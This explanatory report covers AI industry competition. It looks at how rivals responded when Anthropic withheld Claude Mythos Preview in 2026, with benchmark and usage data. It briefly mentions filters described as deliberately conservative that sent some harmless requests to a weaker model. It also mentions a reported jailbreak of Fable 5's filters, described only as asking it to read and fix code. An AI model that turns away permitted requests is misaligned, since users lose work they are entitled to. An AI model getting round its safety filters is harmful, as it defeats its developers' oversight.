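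The product probably mattered at least as much as caution at Google and Anthropic. Developers had been able to pay for models in the GPT-3.5 series for months before ChatGPT, so much of the capability was already on sale. OpenAI trained a version for dialogue, put it on a simple web page and charged nothing. According to Lenny Distilled, Turley considers the price important and thinks that "anyone could have built something like this", though perhaps with a slightly weaker model. In *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, Capelouto (2023) attributes the rush of rival chatbots to how easy ChatGPT was to use.

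But the simple page was worth visiting only if the model was good enough. Fortune reported that within a day of the launch, people were using ChatGPT to debug code and write recipes. Google had designed its early chatbots more for playful conversation in character than for practical tasks, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of an interview with Schulman. LaMDA's conversation in the role of Pluto fits that description. If Google had opened LaMDA to everyone in 2021, it might have had a popular chatbot for entertainment, like Character.AI's, and perhaps a scandal as well.

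OpenAI didn't foresee the success either. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. When Google and Anthropic decided to wait, they couldn't have known how much they might be giving up, and if they expected to lose very little, waiting wasn't much of a sacrifice.

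Neither Google nor Anthropic lost the ability to compete. According to Reuters, Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, largely through coding tools for businesses. In April 2026, it reported annualised revenue of more than $30 billion, compared with $24 billion for OpenAI, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. The comparison favours Anthropic because its figure includes money it passes on to cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI for the first time.

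Google recovered too. Its new Gemini 3 model won wide praise in November 2025. On 1 December, three years and a day after ChatGPT's launch, Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to staff, according to The Straits Times. He postponed work on advertising and AI agents, and encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to the team improving ChatGPT.

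## How did rivals respond to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 without telling the public. When it held back Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, in April 2026, it publicly described what the model could do. Within 16 days, OpenAI had released a cybersecurity model for selected users and a new flagship. Over the following months, other companies in the United States, China and Europe released or promised their own models. How much of this Anthropic caused depends on what each company already had when it heard the news.

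### From the leak to the general release

Rivals heard about the model earlier than Anthropic intended. On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left draft blog posts about it in a public database. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model and called it a "step change" in capabilities. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* said the leaked documents described a new class of models larger than Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest.

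Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with a programme that gave some organisations access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which would use the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so some of Anthropic's competitors may have known what Mythos Preview could do before the public did.

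On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and admitted that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. About two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, on national security grounds. Anthropic nevertheless gave access to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June.

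On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters. Organisations that had been using Mythos Preview got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters lifted. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both models for a few weeks.

### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published its scores on the day of the announcement, in a system card that reported "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. The company also claimed that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to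 it. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, which reveal nothing about a flaw but can later prove that the company knew about it on that date.

Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason, which may have been the most useful disclosure for competitors. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) describes the skills as emerging "somewhat incidentally". Any developer whose models were getting better at coding could therefore expect them to get better at hacking too.

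Anthropic disclosed much less about how it had made the model better in general. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from earlier AI models. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail but called the specifics too "research-sensitive" to publish. Rivals learned that there was a particular advance to look for, but not what it was.

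Anthropic said it restricted access so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good, and so that it could develop filters to block the most dangerous uses. It planned to try those filters first on an Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

### Was the model as strong as Anthropic claimed?

If Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, rivals had less to match. The best independent review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw) as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

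It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations with access to it, publicly recorded high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But the organisations had so much free usage that they may simply have searched harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw may be easier than discovering it.

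An independent researcher also questioned Anthropic's best-known exploit test, which used an imitation of the Firefox browser with some of its protections removed. Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that almost all the successes relied on the same two bugs, and without them the rate was below 5%. The result still supports the claim that the model could build exploits, but only for a narrow set of flaws.

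### Other reasons to restrict access

Some people suspected Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone. Users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some guessed Anthropic was diverting chips to Mythos. Axios reported that Anthropic denied making any changes for that purpose. The price suggests the model was expensive to run. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8 in June.

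Industry estimates published by the Financial Times put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters and Fable 5 at about 5 trillion. If they are right, Anthropic may have lacked the chips to serve the public until it had a smaller model. But Anthropic hadn't confirmed either figure, and if chips were the only constraint, it could have used a high price or a waiting list without vetting its customers.

The same Chinese commentator took Mythos Preview's price as a sign that the best models could become more expensive rather than cheaper, and expected it to become the anchor for later Mythos-class models. Fable 5 launched at 60% less than Mythos Preview but twice the price of Opus 4.8. Customers who remembered the earlier price might have considered it a bargain. That would have helped Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company restricted Mythos Preview for that reason.

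Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Within hours of the announcement, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in financial executives to warn them about the model. Anthropic had a reason to want such attention, since it filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). But Altman was selling a competing product, so his accusation is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

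If caution was a real motive, we would expect Anthropic to have waited for its safeguards before releasing a similar model to everyone, and it mostly did. In April it announced a plan to test filters on an Opus model, and nine days later it released Opus 4.7 with new filters. It then built stronger ones into Fable 5. The last step was surprisingly quick, though. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Nolan that the company felt "more confident" in its safeguards.

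These statements may be compatible. On 2 June, Anthropic said the difficulty was making filters both strong and precise. Penn told Axios that the launch filters were "deliberately more conservative" and that some harmless requests would also go to the weaker Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic may therefore have decided to launch with strong filters and make them precise later. By the launch, OpenAI had also been selling a model with similar skills for more than six weeks, so continuing to withhold Fable 5 would have cost Anthropic more and protected defenders less. No public evidence shows whether that affected the decision.

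### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, seven days after Mythos Preview. The programmer Willison (2026) called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.4 further for security work, so that it refuses fewer legitimate requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it to security companies, organisations and researchers that passed its highest level of checks.

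OpenAI had much of this in place before Anthropic's announcement. It had started the programme behind the release, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as a cybersecurity product. Axios then corrected the article to say that this product was separate from Spud, the code name for OpenAI's next flagship.

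The announcement on 7 April therefore can't have been the reason OpenAI built GPT-5.4-Cyber. The leak twelve days earlier is a more plausible cause, because it came 19 days before OpenAI's own launch and a developer can adapt a finished model much faster than it can train a new one. Alternatively, OpenAI may have begun earlier, while planning the February programme, and then brought the launch forward. Choosing between these explanations would require a dated work plan from March.

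OpenAI used the launch to criticise Anthropic's approach without naming the company in its post. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic had hand-picked its partners, whereas OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identity, for example with a photo of a government document.

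The difference was smaller in practice than it sounds. Most people in the OpenAI programme got ordinary models with looser filters, and only the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Standard noted that OpenAI hadn't named any of its partners. GPT-5.4-Cyber was also based on an older and weaker model than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 had never completed the 32-step simulated attack described below.

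On 7 May, OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its new flagship model for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company aimed to make the model more permissive, not much more capable. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. It will write one for a verified defender but won't run it against a live system, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber will do so in authorised tests. The new version thus changed who could use existing skills and for what, but wasn't a step in development.

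Axios considered Anthropic the first company to limit a new model to a handpicked group because of the model's hacking skills, but OpenAI had a verification programme two months earlier. Anthropic had also announced a verification programme as part of Glasswing, and by October it had three tiers for which security teams could apply. That is closer to OpenAI's system than to Anthropic's original list of partners. If either company copied the other's access rules, Anthropic may have copied OpenAI.

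### Did OpenAI catch up in 16 days?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, known as Spud, on 23 April. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with cyber capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's. Within about two weeks of GPT-5.5's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that the estimate was far too long.

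AISI's main test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking puzzles, Axios reported.

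AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The second simulation in the table, "Cooling Tower", involves an attack on industrial equipment.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, attempts completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in the May results |
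| Cooling Tower, attempts completed | None | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If two models each had a 25% chance of finishing an attempt, their scores over ten attempts would still differ about 80% of the time, so two successes and three successes are practically the same result. Even a gap as large as three successes versus six would arise about a quarter of the time if both models had a 45% chance. The newer Mythos Preview's lead is more convincing because it also completed Cooling Tower, which no other model had.

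According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Some of the tests on which the two models looked equal were also too easy to tell them apart, because both scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI's index allows a rough estimate of the real lag. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. GPT-5.5 came out half a month later, so it was about 7 − 3 − 0.5 = 3.5 months of typical progress behind Mythos Preview. If OpenAI improved at the usual rate from there, it would have matched the April version in early August, about four months after the announcement. But the 90% ranges are three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5, so the true gap could be close to zero or much longer than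 3.5 months.

Rivals therefore took 16 days to match the early version and probably several months to match the one that partners used. Anthropic's estimate of six months was too long for the early version and may have been somewhat too long for the partners' version. Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks gave a more accurate estimate on the day of the announcement, when she told Axios that a similar model would be publicly available within weeks or months.

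In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. GPT-5.5 doesn't contradict this forecast, which is about how widely the capability will spread, not when the first rival will have it. The later forecast may matter more to defenders, because OpenAI put strict filters on the public version of GPT-5.5. Attackers therefore couldn't freely use its full abilities, even though it had come close to Mythos Preview. AISI's simulations had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

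### Why so short a lag points to parallel development

OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, or in the four weeks after the leak. By the time of the leak, Spud had reportedly completed pre-training, the longest stage of training. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* cites an internal memo in which Altman told employees this and said he expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as a new base model that drew on nearly two years of research, according to Firstpost.

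The launch came four weeks after the leak, which fits Altman's forecast, so the date can be explained without Mythos. OpenAI may still have responded to Mythos by moving the launch a few days or by using the last weeks of training to improve the model's security skills.

In the memo, Altman also announced that OpenAI would shut down its video app, Sora, to free up computing power for Spud and other work. He did so before the leak, which shows that OpenAI was already concentrating its resources. If the announcement had come a week after Mythos Preview, many people would have taken it as proof that Anthropic had forced OpenAI to change its plans. Competition with Anthropic may well have been one of the reasons, since the two companies had been fighting over coding customers for some time, but that would be a response to a long rivalry rather than to this model.

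Anthropic and OpenAI may have reached similar hacking capabilities at about the same time because they were doing similar work. Both had been training larger models and improving them at coding, which also made the models better at hacking. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend. A shared cause, such as larger base models or more training on coding tasks, would explain this better than imitation, because OpenAI had no time to copy Mythos Preview.

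Mythos Preview may also have been less exceptional for the industry than for Anthropic. Its general capability score was well above the trend in Anthropic's earlier models. But according to thezvi, the technologist Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and concluded that there was no acceleration once other companies' models were included. His conversion is approximate because Anthropic's own scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. If Naam is right, OpenAI only needed to continue at its existing pace to stay close.

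Altman made a similar claim, saying that OpenAI was seeing "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model, as 80,000 Hours noted. As the chief executive of a rival company, he had an obvious reason to say this, but AISI's tests soon gave his claim some support.

### Google and Meta

Google responded first as a customer and distributor. It was a Glasswing partner, and its cloud service was one of the four places where participants could use Mythos Preview. Google could therefore earn money from a competitor's restricted model, use the model to find flaws in its own software, and learn what the model did well. Amazon and Microsoft were in the same position. This arrangement gave all three companies less reason to rush out a replacement, and it makes them poor examples of rivals shut out by the restriction. Google later gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders first, but more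 than six months after Glasswing began.

Meta released Muse Spark, a new general-purpose model, on 8 April, the day after Anthropic's announcement. It can't have trained the model in response, and one day left little time even to move the launch. Muse Spark also didn't match Mythos Preview in security. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, Muse Spark scored 0% in Meta's own report, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Anthropic's announcement evidently didn't persuade Meta to delay its release.

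### China and Europe

Claude was officially unavailable in China before Mythos, so the restriction didn't take away any authorised access there. Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims about the model, according to ChinaTalk, but some worried that other developers might follow Anthropic's example. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, argued that once the best models were no longer on public sale, companies that were behind could not train on the models' outputs or easily find out how the models solved problems. The article also described an imagined scenario in which Anthropic made money by telling companies that hostile countries would soon have the same abilities and then collecting "protection money" from them.

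At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic refused. American officials told The New York Times that the Chinese government had almost certainly approved the request, while the Chinese embassy said it knew nothing of the request. This suggests that someone in China wanted to use the model, but it doesn't show that any Chinese company changed its research.

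DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in late April, less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. As with GPT-5.5, the announcement came too late for Mythos Preview to have influenced the main training run. Chinese interest in AI that helps to improve itself, one of the subjects people associated with Mythos, also predated the announcement. In March, Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's models, said she expected "self-evolution" to dominate the field for the coming year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*).

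Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, made the most specific promise. In June, he told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That doesn't mean that Z.ai had sped up its work, because a forecast can help a company attract customers and investors even if its plans haven't changed.

By early December 2026, Tang's forecast had not clearly come true. Kimi K3 came close in general ability in July, and ChinaTalk took it as a sign that China was "certainly getting close". Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, on Artificial Analysis' harder tests from October. That comparison isn't quite fair to Tang, because Opus 5.5 came out five months after Mythos Preview, and a Chinese model could match Mythos Preview without matching Opus 5.5. No public result showed a Chinese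 model matching Mythos Preview at building exploits, the skill that made it famous. Tang was nearly right by July if similar general scores count, but if a match has to include hacking ability, he still needed a new model or new test results in the last weeks of the year.

In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was aiming to build a model that could match Mythos in size. Of the Chinese responses, this comes closest to a change in development. A company that had doubted whether such a large model was worth training would have had reason to reconsider after Mythos Preview, much as Google and DeepMind learned from GPT-3 that scaling up worked. But the size of Mythos was an outside estimate, and the comparison doesn't prove that ByteDance was responding to Mythos, since large developers had been building ever larger models for years.

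Mistral AI, a French developer, responded to the restriction by starting work on a model for the many European banks that had no access to Mythos Preview. Banks in the United States, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, had begun testing it. There was demand for an alternative in Europe even though Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, had praised Anthropic for limiting access.

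The banks' demand came partly from the announcement, which had convinced them that such models could find flaws in their systems, and partly from the restriction, which kept them from buying the best-known one. Mistral could benefit from both, even with a weaker model. Its response is the clearest example of a rival that saw customers waiting and tried to serve them, but starting a project doesn't show that Mistral could deliver a comparable model before the banks had other choices. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 by then or soon afterwards, and Fable 5 followed in June.

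### Which responses did Mythos cause?

The table sorts the responses by what each company changed. The evidence that Mythos caused a change is strong if the company or its customers connected the two and no earlier plan explains the change. It is weak if the company would probably have done the same anyway. For models that were already finished, the only open question is whether the company released them earlier because of Mythos.

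| Response | Date in 2026 | Type of response | Evidence that Mythos caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April | Earlier release, at most | Very weak; it came one day later |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | New product variant | Moderate for the launch date and weak for the product, which was nearly finished on 7 April |
| More tiers in Trusted Access for Cyber | 14 April | Changed access rules | Moderate; OpenAI set itself apart from Anthropic's approach, but the programme dated from February |
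| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Earlier release, at most | Weak; the launch fitted a forecast from before the leak |
| Altman's "fear-based marketing" remark | April | Talk | Strong; it was about Mythos |
| DeepSeek's V4 preview | Late April | Earlier release, at most | Very weak; only the timing suggests a link |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | New product variant | Weak; OpenAI had already made a cyber version of its previous model |
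| Z.ai's forecast | June | Talk | Strong for the choice of target, none for faster work |
| ByteDance's very large model | Reported in August | Possibly faster development | Weak; the size is similar, but the motive is unknown |
| Mistral's model for European banks | Spring | New product for an opening | Fairly strong; the customers were banks without access |

ByteDance's plan is the only response that might count as faster development. Any other acceleration would have been hard to see in the spring, because a company that changed its next large training run in April would probably have had little to release before the autumn. By then it would also have seen GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and even its own managers might have struggled to say which model had influenced their decisions.

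## Who gained when access to the leading US models was cut in June 2026?

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost a model they had already started using, whereas the European banks that turned to Mistral had never had Claude Mythos Preview. A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and the model stayed offline until 1 July. Access changed suddenly while the technology stayed the same, so the shutdown is the closest thing to a test of whether rivals gain when the leader's model is unavailable. It gave Chinese developers a new sales argument, and one of them, Z.ai, had a strong new model to sell. But most of June's shift towards Chinese models seems to have happened before the shutdown, and on one large platform OpenAI's share of spending rose while the Chinese developers' share stayed small.

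### From the letter to the return

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. To be sure of complying, the company cut off all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, wrote that the administration had already tried to stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

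The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's filters, that consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, also saw no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

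On 26 June, OpenAI announced its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave access to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limited start and that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". The post also says OpenAI was releasing the model in phases partly because it was unsure how people might use it, so some of the caution may have been the company's own. Hours later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July.

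Anthropic didn't choose its restriction, and OpenAI accepted one at the government's request. The episode is therefore better evidence of what customers and rivals do when a model is unavailable than of how they respond to a cautious developer. A company that never had Mythos Preview could plan around its absence, but one that had built something on Fable 5 lost the model in an evening and had reason to worry about other American models too.

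Rivals also had less to gain than the headlines suggested, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days and customers still had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The software company Vercel runs a gateway through which businesses send requests to many developers' models. In its first four days there, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

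### GLM-5.2, Fugu and Tulongfeng

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was the first to respond. On 13 June, its co-founder Jie Tang announced GLM-5.2 on X and called the sudden restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable". He said some subscribers would get the model at 5:21, the time when Anthropic had received its letter. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares surged when the Hong Kong stock exchange opened the following Monday.

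Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the shutdown, but it may have announced the model earlier in response. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) found no published benchmarks, model card or downloadable weights, and the official blog page didn't load. Developers could send requests to the model from 16 June, and *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the shutdown's effect on usage, dates the release of the weights to 17 June. Z.ai was able to deliver the rest within four days, so it had probably planned to launch that week anyway. If so, the shutdown brought the announcement forward by a few days at most.

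Developers of open-weight models had usually competed on price and on how freely customers could adapt the models. Z.ai could now also offer certainty of access, because no government can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded. The Context pointed out that there was nothing to download on the first day. Customers who used GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own servers still depended on a company that could cut them off.

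Outsiders soon confirmed that GLM-5.2 was good, but not that it equalled Fable 5, and Tang predicted that month that a Chinese model would match Mythos only by the end of the year. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best of any open-weight model, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. It came second to Fable 5 on a leaderboard in which people vote on web development work. In a test by the company Semgrep, it detected security flaws better than Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Customers who couldn't get Fable 5 therefore had a reasonable substitute for some coding jobs, at about a tenth of the price per token.

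The other two launches came with bolder claims. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reported on 28 June that a Chinese and a Japanese company each said their new software matched Anthropic's restricted models. The Japanese company was Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that launched Fugu. *Quantitative Analysis* describes Fugu as a coordinator with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than Fable 5. A coordinator passes parts of a task to other models and combines their answers, so its abilities depend heavily on which models it can call. Sakana could have trained a model of that size fairly quickly, so building Fugu in response to the shutdown would have been more feasible than building a large model. But Sakana may equally have been working on Fugu for months.

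The Chinese product was Tulongfeng, from the security company 360, whose founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it "China's version of Mythos". The comparison explained the product to customers who had been reading about Mythos since April. It doesn't show when 360 began the work or whether the shutdown changed the launch date. *Quantitative Analysis* found that Western developers discussed Tulongfeng mainly as a geopolitical issue and didn't add it to their coding tools.

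| Product | Was the model a response to the shutdown? | Was the date? | Was the sales message? | Evidence of parity with Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | No; one day was far too short | Possibly, by a few days | Yes, explicitly | Outside tests put it near Opus 4.8, below Fable 5 |
| Fugu | Unclear; a small coordinator takes less time to train | Unclear | It invited comparison with the withdrawn models | The company's own claim |
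| Tulongfeng | Unclear | Unclear | It borrowed the name Mythos | The founder's own claim |

### What happened on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects users and developers to hundreds of language models, according to *State of AI* (2026), the company's own study of its data. In May, its customers used the top American and the top Chinese developers' models about equally, measured in tokens. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, Hindustan Times reported. These figures imply that the Chinese share of the two groups' total rose from about 50% to about 64%. American use grew even though the strongest American model was offline for more than half the month.

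These monthly totals can't show whether the change came before or after 12 June, so they don't prove that the shutdown sent customers to China. *Quantitative Analysis* gives weekly shares for eight developers. The table compares three of the four weeks the paper covers, and its totals and changes come from adding and subtracting the paper's figures.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change over the last two weeks, in points |
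|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| **These three American developers** | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.4% | −2.9 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
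| **These five Chinese developers** | 66.8% | 67.6% | 65.8% | −1.8 |

The five Chinese developers already had two-thirds of the tokens in the first week of June, before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Their combined share then stayed almost level and ended the month slightly lower. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same developers, but they suggest that nearly all of the rise from half to two-thirds took place before the shutdown.

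*Quantitative Analysis* instead concludes from the same numbers that GLM "ate" Anthropic's share, because Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the second week while GLM gained 6.7. But Anthropic's weekly volume fell by only 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion, while GLM-5.2's reached about 2.1 trillion. Anthropic might have grown with the market if Fable 5 had stayed online, but keeping its 20.7% share would have given it only about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week, less than half of GLM-5.2's volume. The other four Chinese developers lost a combined 8.5 points over the same two weeks, so GLM-5.2 probably competed at least as much with DeepSeek and MiniMax as with Anthropic.

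Z.ai also started above zero. The same study's daily figures show that customers sent about 63 billion tokens a day to the older GLM-5.1 in early June, nearly 2% of the total. The weekly table seems to leave this usage out.

The daily figures also show that GLM's growth began with a new model, GLM-5.2, not with the shutdown of Fable 5. Use of the older GLM-5.1 fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June and 36 billion on Sunday. On Monday, the first working day without Fable 5, it was 50 billion, still below the earlier average. It jumped to 232 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 became available, and by Friday customers had largely moved to the new model. GLM-5.1 gained nothing from the shutdown alone, which suggests that customers did not rush to any available Chinese substitute. Some may have been waiting for GLM-5.2 after Tang's announcement, and the shutdown may have made them more eager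 to try it.

### Why the growth might have happened anyway

Prices were falling and use of Chinese models was growing before the 12 June shutdown, so any estimate of the shutdown's effect has to account for that growth. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its latest model permanent. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1% to 17% that month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). CNBC figures cited by Park show that Chinese models have had at least 30% of business tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February.

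New models also attract customers without help from a government. Tunguz, an investor who tracks OpenRouter's data, finds that developers test new models on a large scale and that token use then surges. *Quantitative Analysis* cites figures from the research organisation RAND showing that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025. The leading American models were still available then. GLM-5.2 was cheap, open and well reviewed, and might have grown almost as fast if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

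OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of the market for Fable 5. They use a service for comparing and switching models, so they switch more easily than a bank with a long contract. They also mostly buy cheap models. In August, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art, and the six most popular models cost about 2.5% of Fable 5's price, Tunguz calculated. Someone sorting millions of customer emails with a cheap model in May wouldn't have used Fable 5 in June even if it had been available.

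Counting tokens also gives more weight per dollar to cheaper models. Suppose one company spends $100 on a model that costs $10 per million tokens, and another spends $100 on a model that costs $0.20 per million. The first company buys 10 million tokens and the second buys 500 million, so the cheaper model's developer would have 98% of the tokens but half the money.

### Where the money went

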